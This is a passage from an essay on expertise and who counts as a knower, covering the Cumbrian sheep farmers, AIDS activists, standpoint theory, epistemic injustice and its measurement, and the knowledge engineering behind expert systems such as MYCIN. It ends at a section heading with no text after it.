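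These activists had unusual advantages. The gay movement already had organisations it could mobilise and experience of challenging doctors, who had once classed homosexuality as an illness. Its communities included physicians, scientists and teachers, and their dominant members were white, middle-class men with money and political connections. Epstein also says that ordinary political pressure was necessary at some points, and that medicine is easier for outsiders to influence than most sciences. The case shows that people can learn to discuss a technical field with its specialists without first taking a degree in it. It is much weaker evidence that specialists would have listened to a poorer or less organised group of patients.

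### How far should the circle extend?

Wynne's farmers and Epstein's activists both became standard examples of "lay expertise". Collins and Evans think the phrase is contradictory, because a layperson is by definition not an expert, and misleading, because it suggests that expertise is spread through the whole public. The farmers were a small group of specialists without certificates. Collins and Evans call such people experience-based experts.

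Collins and Evans's theory responds to two problems. The problem of legitimacy is that the public may reject decisions that certified experts make in private. In their view, sociologists had helped to solve it by showing that useful technical knowledge exists outside the official scientific community. But that created the problem of extension, which is how far the right to take part in technical decisions should extend. If credentials do not set the limit, something else has to, or everyone's opinion about caesium in peat will count equally. Collins and Evans acknowledge that legitimacy was still the more urgent problem in practice.

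To draw a new boundary, they distinguish levels of expertise, starting from their own experience as sociologists who study scientists. A sociologist who begins to study physicists has no expertise in physics. After enough conversation she may have interactional expertise, which is enough command of a field's language to discuss it with its practitioners without being able to do their work. (People now ask whether a language model can have it too.) The physicists have contributory expertise, which is enough skill to do the field's work and add to it. Collins and Evans then propose four theses about combining the knowledge of different groups:

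1. Two groups can combine their contributory expertise even if only one of them has interactional expertise in the other's field.
2. In that case, only the group with the interactional expertise can take responsibility for combining them.
3. The other group should have a representative who understands enough of both fields to make sure that this happens honestly.
4. Anyone who translates between two fields needs interactional expertise in both, and some further skill at seeing things from another person's position.

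In Cumbria, the scientists needed to learn only enough about hill farming to understand what the farmers could tell them, and the farmers did not need to learn radiochemistry. Since the scientists seemed unwilling to learn this much, Collins and Evans suggest that the farmers would have done better with a go-between, such as a scientist from Greenpeace or Wynne himself.

The scientists at the local research institute did more or less what the first two theses recommend, and it worked. The suggestion about a go-between is less convincing. The farmers' warning that fenced sheep lose condition was in plain English, and the scientists presumably understood it. They ignored it because they did not think it worth acting on, and a go-between could have changed that only if the scientists respected him or her more than the farmers. Collins and Evans partly admit this when they say that a go-between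 might make the farmers' point harder to resist.

They also separate expertise from political rights. The farmers had one claim to be heard because they owned the sheep and another because they understood them. If London financiers had bought all the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers, the financiers would have had the owners' rights, but the farmers would still have had all the expertise. An owner can state her wishes in a survey or through a solicitor, but nobody can exercise a skill on someone else's behalf, and a survey cannot replace an expert's judgment when an experiment takes an unexpected turn.

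The boundary excludes many people with excellent credentials. Collins and Evans would give an astronomer who has never worked on soil no more authority on caesium in peat than an ordinary citizen. The boundary can also mean less public involvement. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask built to carry nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said that anyone not convinced by this would not be convinced by anything. But the board had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon, and there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Other experts pointed out that wheels could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse, and that rails could have pierced the flask. Few viewers could have known that these details mattered. Collins and Evans would have left the verdict to specialists, including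 some from environmental groups.

### Farmers, astrologers and patients

Sheep farmers easily qualify as experts on sheep. Collins and Evans go further and credit them with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland, because Sellafield had been there for decades. This seems mistaken. Nobody can see or smell caesium, and Wynne says that there had been little or no monitoring of the high fells before Chernobyl, so the farmers had no way to learn what radioactivity did there, however long they had lived with it. Living near Sellafield had instead taught them how far to believe its managers, a useful ability to judge people that Collins and Evans call discrimination.

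Astrologers are a harder case because Collins accepts that someone can be an expert in astrology. Collins and Evans still keep astrologers out of technical decisions by excluding astrology as a field. They suggest that the farmers' knowledge is continuous with that of radiation ecologists and an astrologer's is not, but concede that they have almost nothing more to say about how to make this choice. They ultimately appeal to the kind of scientific society they prefer to live in. Anyone who accepts that expertise is real can give a simpler reason for treating the two groups differently. The farmers' warning about the fences came true, and astrologers would need to show that their forecasts do better than guesses.

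Scientists have accepted uncertified experts when it suited them. After the French researcher Jacques Benveniste reported effects from solutions so dilute that none of the original substance remained, scientists called in stage magicians to help examine the work. Magicians know how people fool others and themselves, which few biologists have reason to study. Collins and Evans think it is reasonable for magicians to advise on trickery, but a dereliction of duty for scientists to leave the verdict to them.

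Being ill does not by itself make a patient an expert. Someone who has adjusted her own insulin for twenty years has probably gained a skill, and may know better than her doctor how a missed meal will affect her. But she can't judge from that experience whether a new drug works in general, because she can't see what would have happened without it. Collins and Evans mention the citizens' groups that campaigned for Laetrile, a supposed cancer cure that the FDA called a hoax. A patient's right to refuse treatment is a right over her own body and requires no expertise.

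Collins and Evans say that the AIDS activists got into the scientific discussion once they had gained interactional expertise. This fits Epstein's first tactic well but leaves out much of the rest. Epstein argues that the activists also changed what counted as credibility in research, so that their own strengths began to count. A theory of which skills people need to take part does not explain how some of those people changed which skills were needed.

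### Who decides what the question is?

Wynne never accepted Collins and Evans's reading of the sheep farmers. Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"*, complains that they and other critics treat every dispute between scientists and the public as a dispute about who knows the answer, when often the two sides disagree about what the question is. For example, when officials treat genetically modified crops purely as a matter of risk, anyone who objects appears to have misunderstood the risk, though they may be worried about who will own and control the technology, or where it is leading. Wynne says Collins and Evans likewise reduce nuclear power to the question of whether it is safe, as if parliament had already settled everything else.

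On this view, all citizens are qualified to help decide what a public issue is about, though not to answer the specialist questions that follow. Wynne claims that people know more than scientists think they do, and know some relevant things better than scientists, but denies having said that the public knows better than scientists. Wynne also suggests that the more power people have, the less they reflect on the limits of their own knowledge, an idea that has something in common with standpoint theory. In *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, Sheila Jasanoff (2003) likewise objected that politics is involved in framing an issue as technical in the first place.

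Collins and Evans can answer by pointing to their original paper, where they say that certified specialists should not decide alone what to do about genetically modified crops, partly because the specialists may not have been asked the questions that concern the public. They leave ethics and the acceptable level of risk to the political side of a decision. In a later defence, they add that it can take half a century to find out which decision was right, and that until then the most anyone can do is make the best decision, which means taking advice from the best experts. Wynne replies that the technical and political sides are not separate in practice, because what officials present to the public as pure science already includes choices about what matters.

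The limit on caesium in lamb is an example of such a choice. A monitor with a counter could answer the technical question of whether a lamb contained more than 1,000 becquerels per kilogram, but whether that was the right question depended on what the restrictions were for. If they were meant to protect people who eat lamb, what mattered was those people's radiation dose, which also depends on how much lamb they eat. Nisbet says that the authorities were right to use the limit just after the accident but then kept it for years without question. When the Food Standards Agency finally had the doses estimated, using surveys from 2010 and 2011, they ranged from under 0.05 to 0.21 millisieverts a year for the most highly exposed consumers, below the usual reference level of 1 millisievert a year for long-term exposure. The agency lifted the restrictions after a public consultation.

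Both sides can claim support from this. Specialists had to calculate the doses, and new international guidance from radiation experts led the agency to ask about them. But the farmers had lived for more than twenty years with the answer to a question that no longer served its purpose, and the choice of question had looked like part of the science. Asking which parts of a decision are technical, as Collins and Evans recommend, is probably useful as long as people outside the specialism can challenge the answer. A radiologist hired to label lesions as malignant or benign is in a similar position to the monitor with the counter. She may be excellent at labeling and still have no opportunity to say that doctors need to know something else.

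### Expertise as a network

Wynne, Epstein, and Collins and Evans all ask which people have expertise or get credit for it. The sociologist Gil Eyal treats expertise as a network that connects people, tools and institutions, rather than something a person owns. His main example is autism. As The Society Pages summarises the argument, a new kind of expertise came from changed relationships among parents, therapists, researchers and activists, not from experts acquiring new knowledge or skills. Parents began to help diagnose and treat their children, and doctors took their observations more seriously. Diagnoses of autism then rose, while diagnoses of childhood schizophrenia, whose treatment did not involve parents, fell.

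In Collins and Evans's terms, the question is whether the parents had contributory expertise. Many surely knew a great deal about their own children, but they had known it before, and it had made little difference to diagnosis. Eyal's approach better explains why that knowledge began to matter. It also fits what happened in Cumbria after 1986. No single person could certify that a lamb was safe to eat. It took farmers to gather the sheep, monitors with counters, a paint mark that buyers recognised, and inspectors at the slaughterhouses. In 1989 the inspectors tested more than 11,000 carcasses from the restricted areas and found none over the limit.

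The network view is less helpful to someone who has to decide whom to consult. A network can also work smoothly and be wrong. More diagnoses of autism might mean that doctors now recognise children they used to miss, or that they apply the label too freely, and we cannot tell which from the number of people who cooperate in making a diagnosis. Individual skill also still matters within a network, since somebody has to notice that a fenced sheep is losing condition.

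If Eyal is even partly right, a team that hires a few radiologists to label images gets less of their expertise than it may think, because they usually cannot ask for another scan or call the surgeon while labelling.

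## Does social position affect what people know and whether they are believed?

Wynne's suggestion that powerful people reflect less on the limits of their knowledge is close to an argument feminists had made since the 1970s. Standpoint theory holds that people with little power may know some things better than the people above them, partly because of their position. The idea goes back to Hegel, who thought slavery was easier to understand from the slave's side than the master's, and to Marx and Georg Lukács, who thought much the same about workers and owners. The political theorist Nancy Hartsock extended it to women in a 1983 essay, reprinted as Hartsock (2020), *The Feminist Standpoint*. Women's work in the home and as mothers differs systematically from men's, and Hartsock expected such different lives to produce different views of society. Hartsock wrote that where one group dominates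 another, the rulers' view will be "both partial and perverse".

Few people deny that people with different lives learn different things. According to Wylie and Sismondo, in *Standpoint Theory*, the controversial claim is that some social positions can give people a better view, not just a different one. The argument has three premises: a person's position shapes her experience, her experience gives her evidence that others lack, and critical reflection can turn that evidence into an advantage on some questions.

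### What a housekeeper knows

The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins observed that Black women in domestic service in the United States had long known white families' most intimate secrets. The philosopher Alison Wylie builds on this in *Why Standpoint Matters* (Wylie, 2003) with the example of Blanche, the heroine of a detective novel by Barbara Neely. Blanche is a Black housekeeper who works out which of her rich white employers' secrets led to a murder. Because the example is fictional, it illustrates how a housekeeper might come to know more than her employers but is not evidence that real housekeepers do.

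The first premise is easy to accept. Blanche cooks the family's meals, makes their beds and empties their bins, so she sees parts of the household that they don't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* gives a simpler example from Terri Elliot, in which one person sees the entrance to a building and a wheelchair user sees stairs with no ramp. But a car mechanic also learns things from experience that other people don't, so this premise gives no special importance to a lack of power.

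Power matters more for the second premise. Blanche's employers assume she is stupid and talk in front of her as if she were not there, which they would not do with a guest. She also has to predict their moods to keep her job, while they can safely ignore hers. Māori people had a similar reason to learn English after colonisation, but the colonists could manage without learning Māori. Blanche checks what she sees against what Miz Minnie knows about white families from the Black people who work for them.

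This evidence has limits. Wylie cites the philosopher Uma Narayan, who points out that oppression often includes a lack of education, so oppressed people may know how their oppression works from day to day without knowing what caused it. Workers in a factory on the Mexican border may know how managers get more work out of them, but not why the company moved there from West Virginia. A housekeeper may overhear that the family is short of money without knowing what is in its bank accounts.

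The third premise is about what people do with their evidence. A housekeeper might accept her employers' picture of her. Collins describes the "Mammy" stereotype of the faithful Black servant devoted to her white family, and argues that such images also influence how Black women see themselves. If a housekeeper who blames herself for her low pay compares wages with housekeepers in other homes, she may discover that they all earn the same and start to ask why. Standpoint theorists reserve the word "standpoint" for this kind of critical understanding, which a group achieves together, and distinguish it from the perspective that everyone has.

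*What Knowers Know Well* (Wylie, 2011) refines the theory using a real case from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Senior women in its School of Science had each met obstacles that could have been bad luck. They compared their experiences and pressed for an investigation. The resulting 1999 report found that women received less pay, laboratory space and other resources than men with equal accomplishments. The women's advantage was largely that they knew what to measure, and because other people could then check their suspicion against the figures, the case is better evidence than the novel.

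Critical reflection isn't always necessary for noticing what a field has neglected, however. Nearly half of those who attended the first conference on the archaeology of gender, in 1989, said they had no affiliation with feminism, yet women in the field had raised questions about gender that archaeologists had neglected. Wylie thinks working as women in a discipline built around men was enough to make some of them notice the gaps.

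*The self undermining of feminist standpoint theory* (2025), a post on the blog Love of All Wisdom, criticizes the theory for losing the materialism that once justified it. Wylie's version does give up Hartsock's general reason for expecting rulers to misunderstand society. It instead explains each case separately, for example by who overhears whom or who has to predict whose moods, and any of these explanations could turn out to be false. The change seems worthwhile, though it means nobody can say in advance which social position will help with which question.

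### Authority, disagreement and bias

Wylie doubts that any standpoint theorist ever held the view critics often attribute to them, that identity gives people automatic authority. *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (Harding 1993) argues that the lives of marginalised people supply research with problems and questions, while the answers may lie elsewhere, for example in the decisions of policymakers. Anyone can start from those questions, as Hegel did when he analysed the relationship between master and slave from the slave's position, though he was not a slave himself.

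Some standpoint theorists hold that only members of a marginalised group can achieve its standpoint. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, shows that if this is true, and nobody without the standpoint can understand certain important matters, then people in dominant groups can never understand those matters, however hard they try. Tilton thinks this conclusion is false and a convenient excuse for ignorance. The philosopher Kate Manne used reasoning of this kind to explain why a book on misogyny concentrated on straight white women.

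The white feminist Susan Brownmiller argued in 1975 that rape was a means of social control, but she repeated the myth that Black men were especially likely to rape. Gerda Lerner, also a white feminist, had already attacked that myth in 1972. Brownmiller's social position may help explain her mistake, but it didn't make the mistake inevitable, since Lerner shared that position and rejected the myth.

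The charge of automatic authority therefore fails against the careful versions of the theory. Tilton still thinks that a woman is likely to be a better judge than a man of whether their philosophy department is sexist. That is a good reason to ask her first, but other evidence can outweigh what she says. The encyclopedia entry *Feminist Epistemology* mentions a related charge that is harder to answer, that standpoint theorists can't say which standpoints are privileged without arguing in a circle. If a housekeeper counts as having reflected critically only when she agrees with the theorist, her agreement proves nothing. Theorists can escape the circle by testing her claims in some other way, for example with figures like those from MIT.

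Another objection is that members of the same group disagree with one another. Hartsock's essay set aside the differences between women to look for what they had in common. But Blanche and the woman who employs her have different interests in what happens in the kitchen. Harding replies that there is no typical woman's life and that researchers should start from many different lives, including ones that conflict. Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, agrees that there is no single feminist standpoint, and adds that the views of the oppressed are not "innocent" and need critical examination like any others.

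This reply works when standpoint theory is used to find questions, but not when it is used to answer them. Two housekeepers who see their employer differently give a researcher more to investigate. But if one says that the employer pays fairly and the other says that she cheats them, standpoint theory doesn't settle who is right, and the researcher has to look at the wages. One housekeeper also can't speak for all of them.

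The third objection is that the theory seems to undermine itself. Feminists criticise science for being biased towards men, but if everyone's knowledge is partial, it is unclear why that bias is a fault. The philosopher Louise Antony called this the bias paradox. Haraway rejects both apparent solutions, which are to claim a view from nowhere ("the god trick") or to treat all views as equally good. Harding says that some positions limit people's knowledge more than others, and that sexist and feminist theories contradict each other as plainly as flat-earthers and astronomers do.

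The paradox partly depends on two meanings of "partial", which can mean incomplete or distorted. Knowledge can be incomplete without being distorted, just as a map can leave things out without putting the river in the wrong place. The feminist complaint is about distortion. To tell the difference, Wylie asks whether a claim fits the evidence in detail, applies to other cases, agrees with what else is known and explains what happened. Political neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting these familiar standards.

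That resolves the paradox logically, but people still have to apply the standards, and they may all make the same mistake. Harding points out that when different teams repeat an experiment, differences in their values tend to show up as differences in the results, but values they all share don't show up. A whole science can therefore have the same problem as the ten annotators who learned from one guideline.

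### Criticism that gets an answer

The philosopher Helen Longino made this problem the basis of an account of objectivity, set out in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). Evidence supports a theory only with the help of background assumptions. For example, archaeologists who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution took chipped stones as evidence of hunting, while others saw in the same stones tools that women used to prepare plants. A researcher may not notice such an assumption, but someone who doesn't share it may. Longino therefore treats objectivity as a property of communities, which have more of it the better they meet four conditions:

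1. **Venues.** There are public places to criticise evidence, methods and assumptions, and the community values criticism there much as it values new research.
2. **Uptake.** People respond to criticism, and over time it changes what the community believes.
3. **Public standards.** Critics and defenders share some standards they can appeal to, and the standards are themselves open to criticism.
4. **Tempered equality of intellectual authority.** Agreement comes from argument and not from political or economic power. The equality is "tempered" because people may still give more weight to someone who knows more.

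The sheep farmers in Cumbria could at least voice their warning about the fences, though it was ignored, whereas a radiologist who can enter only "malignant" or "benign" has nowhere to raise a concern.

Longino's second condition requires critics to respond to criticism too, so the fourth does not oblige scientists to argue forever with flat-earthers who ignore every answer. A more serious difficulty is that a community could meet all four conditions and still be wrong if nobody in it thinks to question a shared assumption. Longino therefore says that communities should take active steps to develop alternative points of view.

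Standpoint theory suggests, more specifically, looking for those points of view among the people whom existing arrangements serve badly. Longino's account explains what has to happen once those people are included. The two are easy to combine, and Bueter (2024) comes close to doing so in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, arguing that science needs diversity of both social position and values, but that diversity is not enough unless institutions also counter epistemic injustice, the wrong of treating someone unfairly in their capacity as a knower.

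### Being disbelieved and lacking the words

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker described two forms of this injustice. One of them, testimonial injustice, happens when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare* (Pozzi, 2024) gives the example of a physician who thinks women are apt to complain and so dismisses a woman's account of her symptoms.

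Goldman's formula can show how large such a mistake is. Suppose the physician starts at even odds that the woman has a certain illness, and her description is four times as likely if she has it as if she doesn't. The physician should now be 80% confident that she is ill. If prejudice makes the physician treat the description as only 1.5 times as likely, that confidence will be 60%, and she may not get a test she needs. The physician has also wronged her as someone with knowledge to offer.

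Hermeneutical injustice happens when people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because shared concepts don't cover it. The gap exists because people like them have had little part in shaping those concepts. Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s. A professor repeatedly groped her, and the stress eventually made her quit. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted name for what had happened, so she gave "personal reasons", and the authorities turned her down. Women who met to discuss such experiences found that many of them had similar stories, and in 1975 they settled on the term "sexual harassment". These meetings are also an example of how a group achieves a standpoint.

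Kristie Dotson (2012), in *A Cautionary Tale*, argued that Fricker's two forms leave out a third, which Dotson calls contributory injustice. Marginalised people often have concepts for their experiences, but people with more power refuse to use them. Suppose that a few years after Wood's case a woman reports sexual harassment, and her manager, who has heard the term, insists on recording a "personality clash". The manager is refusing her contribution to how the company describes what happened. This need not be testimonial injustice, because the manager may believe every fact she reports, and it isn't a gap in her understanding, because she has the words.

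Experts can easily do the same to one another or to outsiders, since every specialism has its preferred terms. But not every refusal is an injustice. An astronomer who won't describe someone's bad luck in astrological terms has a good reason that the manager lacks, because astrological concepts don't help to predict anything.

### When doubt is fair

Giving someone's word little credibility is sometimes fair. A detective is sensible to doubt a housekeeper's opinion of what is in a will she has never seen. If the same detective doubts her account of a quarrel she overheard, just because she is a housekeeper, that is testimonial injustice. The detective should ask what she was in a position to know and how reliable she has been on such matters.

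A hearer can also misjudge a speaker without being unjust. Fricker describes a shy speaker who avoids eye contact and hesitates mid-sentence, which the hearer takes as signs of lying. The speaker deserved more credibility, but the hearer made an innocent mistake. Fricker also allows hearers to rely on accurate generalisations, such as that people selling used cars have a motive to praise the cars. Prejudice differs because it resists evidence, so one useful test is whether the hearer would change their mind on learning more about the speaker.

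The test doesn't cover every case. If a school system has kept a group from learning statistics, a hearer may be right to doubt a member's statistical analysis, even though her lack of training results from an injustice. The remedy is to teach her statistics rather than to give her more credibility on the subject. Until then, the hearer has reason to listen to her on matters she has seen for herself.

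Stinson and Vlaad (2024), in *A feeling for the algorithm*, discuss a case of doubt that went on too long. In a video from 2017, an automatic dispenser gives soap to a white man but not to a Black man, until he holds a white paper towel under it. Some people who replied thought the video was a hoax, or that the man was holding his hand at the wrong angle. Many assumed that only this machine was badly calibrated. Doubt about a single video is reasonable, but those who blamed a single machine ignored other people of colour who replied that they had noticed the same thing, and engineers who replied that it was a known problem with these devices.

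Others argued that the engineers' identities were irrelevant, because anyone who knew to test the device on different skin tones could have found the fault. That is true, and it fits Harding's claim that marginalised lives provide the questions and anyone can look for the answers, but somebody still has to think of the test. Stinson and Vlaad report that computer scientists commonly try their programs on themselves first, and that the three most cited papers on face recognition all include the authors' own faces among the test images. A team whose members all have light skin could therefore easily miss the problem. Stinson and Vlaad also warn against relying on token representatives, because no one person has the experience to represent everybody, and someone without allies or power can change very little.

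### A risk score against a patient

Pozzi applies Fricker's ideas to software that estimates how likely a patient is to misuse opioids. Prescription monitoring programmes in the United States can give doctors such scores. Suppose a patient in pain says she has never misused a drug, but her score is high. If the doctor believes the score by default and withholds the medication, Pozzi holds that the patient has suffered a testimonial injustice induced by machine learning, whether or not the score was accurate.

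Whether this doubt is unjust or fair depends partly on how accurate the score is. Imagine 1,000 patients, 50 of whom misuse opioids, and a score that flags 80% of those who do and 10% of those who don't. It flags 40 of the 50 and 95 of the other 950. So a flagged patient has about a 30% chance of misusing opioids, compared with 5% for all patients. The physician has good reason to ask more questions, but not to assume that a flagged patient who denies misuse is lying, since about 70% of flagged patients don't misuse opioids.

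Pozzi seems to go too far in setting accuracy aside. A physician who knows how often the score is wrong, weighs it accordingly and still listens to the patient is treating her fairly, even if the conclusion is wrong. Pozzi's case is stronger when the physician defers to the score automatically and neither of them can find out how the system reached it, because the patient then can't answer the evidence against her. If the data also reflect the prejudices of earlier doctors, the score can pass these on through a physician who has none. Fricker's original account of prejudiced hearers doesn't easily cover this possibility.

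### Measuring epistemic unfairness

Developers already test whether software treats groups equally, usually by comparing error rates. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that such tests can miss epistemic injustice and propose measures of their own. They begin with a gap:

Δ = |I* − I|

Here I* is the ideal condition and I is the actual one. For testimonial injustice, I* is the speaker's reliability and I is the credibility they receive. For hermeneutical injustice, the ideal is full access to the shared stock of concepts, and the gap is the part a person can't access. For contributory injustice, the gap is the part of a marginalised group's concepts that is missing from the shared stock.

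They then borrow indices that economists use for income. One is the Gini index, which for N people with amounts ν₁ to ν_N and an average of ν̄ is:

G = (sum of |νᵢ − νⱼ| over all pairs i, j) / (2N²ν̄)

This measure of inequality is 0 when everyone has the same amount and rises as a few people hold more of the total. It can be applied to a resource, such as credibility, or to an opportunity the system creates, such as the chance that other users will see a post.

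The new measures can detect inequality that equality of opportunity, a common fairness test, misses. In a hypothetical professional network, 100 men and 100 women each write ten posts that deserve promotion. One system promotes five posts by each person. Another promotes all ten posts by 50 of the men and 50 of the women, and none by anyone else. Both systems pass the test because they promote half of the deserving posts in each group. But the Gini index for promoted posts is 0 under the first system and 0.5 under the second. Detecting this difference is especially useful because promotion can bring attention that leads to more promotion.

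Quaresmini and colleagues tried the indices on a simulated network of 100 users in two equal groups with different opinions. Over 50 steps, the platform either left users' influence alone, repeatedly boosted one group, or boosted a random half of the users. Both boosts made attention more unequal, the random one more so. But the dissimilarity index, which measures how separated the two groups are, rose substantially only when the platform boosted one group. Someone who looked only at overall inequality might therefore have preferred boosting one group to boosting users at random.

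The results for opinions are harder to interpret. The ratio between the top and bottom fifths of users was 2.668 when the platform boosted one group, compared with 2.330 when it did nothing. Such a ratio makes sense for income, where more is better, but an opinion is not a quantity that people want more of, and the ratio depends on how the question is worded. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 1 and the top and bottom fifths average 0.8 and 0.3, a ratio of about 2.7. If the researchers had asked the same users about the opposite claim, the averages would be 0.7 and 0.2, and the ratio would be 3.5.

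The indices also measure how evenly credibility is distributed, whereas testimonial injustice depends on whether people receive the credibility they deserve. Take four speakers, two who are right 90% of the time and two who are right 30% of the time. If a platform gives each a credibility of 0.6, the Gini index is 0, even though the platform underrates both reliable speakers. If it gives each the credibility they deserve, the index rises to 0.25. Applying the index to the gaps between assigned and deserved credibility doesn't help in the first case, because the formula ignores whether a gap is an excess or a deficit. All four gaps are 0.3, so the index is again 0. Quaresmini and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrate on deficits and leave undeserved excesses of credibility to later work.

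Even measuring the gap requires knowing how reliable each speaker is. This may be possible for forecasts, but there may be no better evidence of a patient's pain than the patient's own report. An evaluator who uses a doctor's opinion as the standard will miss any injustice caused by the doctor's prejudice. Quaresmini and colleagues call the choice of such stand-ins for reliability a central challenge, and say that their measures do not capture everything that makes an epistemic injustice wrong. In particular, the measures do not distinguish a gap of 0.3 caused by prejudice from one caused by an innocent mistake.

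Hermeneutical injustice poses the hardest problem because the measure compares the concepts a person can access with those that society already shares. In 1974 "sexual harassment" was not yet a shared concept, so if Carmita Wood had access to every concept that was, her measured gap would have been zero.

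## How much of what experts know can be put into a machine?

Like Carmita Wood, who had no name for what had happened to her, experts often can't put what they know into words, though usually for less unjust reasons. Engineers ran into this problem when they tried to write expertise down as computer programs called expert systems, which were popular from the 1970s to the 1990s. These programs applied a list of rules, drawn mainly from interviews with specialists, to the facts of a case.

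### A specialist in several hundred rules

The interviewers called themselves knowledge engineers. Roy writes in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation* that they were usually graduate students who sat face to face with an expert and slowly turned complicated inferences into simple rules. An engineer might ask a specialist how she identifies a bacterium, write a rule, run the program on an old case and show her where its answer differed from hers. She would explain what the rule had missed, and the engineer would add another rule.

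MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, identified the bacteria behind serious infections and recommended antibiotics. It had several hundred rules. In plain English, one of them was:

IF the organism stains gram-positive, AND it is round, AND it grows in chains, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

The 0.7 is a "certainty factor", the specialist's estimate of how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. If the facts were doubtful, the program took the least certain condition and multiplied. Suppose the laboratory was sure of the stain and the shape but only 0.8 sure of the chains. The conclusion then got 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If a separate rule supported the same conclusion with a strength of 0.5, the program closed half of the remaining gap to certainty:

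0.56 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.78

Anyone who knows some bacteriology can read such a rule and dispute it, which is not true of the weights in a neural network. The rules could also work well. In a test that Victor Yu and colleagues reported in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing who or what had proposed them. MYCIN's treatments got an acceptability rating of 65%, while those of five specialists on the medical faculty got between 42.5% and 62.5%. But doctors never used MYCIN routinely, and Roy notes that the intended users resisted many expert systems that performed very well.

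Expert systems also tended to fail suddenly when a case fell outside their subject, which their builders called falling off the "knowledge cliff". A program with rules only about infections would look for a bacterium in a patient who was bleeding from a gunshot wound. The builders saw this as a technical problem that more rules would solve, and the Cyc project set out to write down common sense as well.

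### What the builders left out

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe thought the cliff had other causes too. She observed and interviewed knowledge engineers in several academic laboratories, and published her main findings in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993). The engineers thought it almost obvious that knowledge was something experts had and novices lacked, and that their task was to get it out of the experts. According to Roy's summary, they also assumed that people reason by formal rules much like those in their programs, and that everything useful was in the expert's head rather than in how a workplace was organised.

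These assumptions affected how the builders worked. Most systems drew on a single expert, whom they took to represent the whole field. The builders relied on interviews, which capture only what the expert is aware of knowing. Anthropologists also watch people at work, because what people do often differs from what they say they do. A specialist might tell an interviewer that she reads the laboratory result and then chooses an antibiotic. Someone who followed her at work might see her first ask a nurse how the sample was taken. A program built from the interview would omit that question.

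Forsythe noticed similar gaps in how the engineers described their own jobs. They said their work was designing and programming, and left out the meetings, messages and administration that took up much of their day. People who overlook such tasks in their own work are unlikely to ask an expert about them.

The fieldwork is good evidence of what the engineers assumed, but weaker evidence that their assumptions caused the systems to fail. A better test would be to compare two systems on the same subject, one built from interviews alone and one from observation as well. *Knowing Engineers?*, by the innovation scholar James Fleck, responds to Forsythe, who then replied. Roy objects that Forsythe looked at too narrow a group. Other artificial intelligence researchers were writing that any representation of knowledge is a stand-in that has to omit something. On this view, the engineers thought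 of knowledge as rules largely because rules were all their programs could hold.

### Mining or modelling?

Some of the harshest criticism came from other engineers. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a leading developer of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck had described the job as "mining those jewels of knowledge" out of experts' heads. Bradshaw and Boose, who built tools for knowledge engineers at the aircraft manufacturer Boeing, called this metaphor dangerously misleading in *Mediating Representations for Knowledge Acquisition* (1992). In their view, experts construct a model together with the engineer rather than recite knowledge already complete in their minds, and what belongs in the model depends on its purpose.

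They also thought engineers wrote rules too early. Once the knowledge existed only as code, the expert could no longer read or correct it. They proposed working first in a form that both sides understood, such as a repertory grid. To make one, an engineer could show a radiologist three old images and ask how two of them are alike and different from the third. She might answer that two lesions have smooth edges and the other has a ragged one. "Smooth to ragged" becomes a scale, and she rates every image on it from 1 to 5. Other sets of three produce other scales. If two lesions end up with the same ratings but she would treat them differently, the grid lacks a distinction she uses, and the engineer can ask her what it is.

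A grid can therefore bring out things that the radiologist has never said. Bradshaw and Boose admit that simple grids could not hold some kinds of information. They also suggest that engineers should ask how useful a model is for understanding the subject, since every model oversimplifies and so none is correct. That seems reasonable for comparing space station designs, one of their projects, but a patient mainly needs the diagnosis to be right.

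### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Even with a grid, the expert has to put the distinction into words. Whether she can do so depends on why she hasn't already. Harry Collins distinguishes three possible reasons in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but don't. They may keep it secret, wrongly assume that the listener has it, or not realise that it matters. In the early 1970s Collins studied scientists who were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and those who did succeed had been in contact with someone who had a working laser. One electrical lead had to be short, for example, and some builders got this right by copying a working machine without knowing that the length mattered. Once somebody noticed that it did, they could explain it to others in one sentence.

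Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the limits of human bodies and brains. The philosopher Michael Polanyi's example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who leans at an angle θ while moving at speed v stays balanced if she follows a curve of radius:

r = v² / (g × tan θ)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 10 degrees, the radius is about 14 metres, and at twice the speed it is about 58. Nobody can learn to ride from this formula, because people can't calculate fast enough to stay upright. A computer can, and engineers have built robots that ride bicycles. Collins therefore sees no obstacle in principle to giving machines this kind of knowledge, though they may use a very different mechanism from ours.

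The cyclist needs collective tacit knowledge to ride in traffic. She has to judge whether a driver who has caught her eye will let her through, and the answer differs between cities and changes over time. Collins locates this knowledge in the society and thinks individuals acquire it only by living there. His main example is language, which its speakers keep changing and whose rules nobody has fully written down. He argued that machines could not acquire this kind of knowledge because nobody knew how to build one that could take part in a society as its members do.

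The distinction is useful because experts can't say how they do something for several different reasons. Better interviews help with relational knowledge, while a machine may be able to learn somatic skills from examples without anyone describing them.

### Five tools in one hospital

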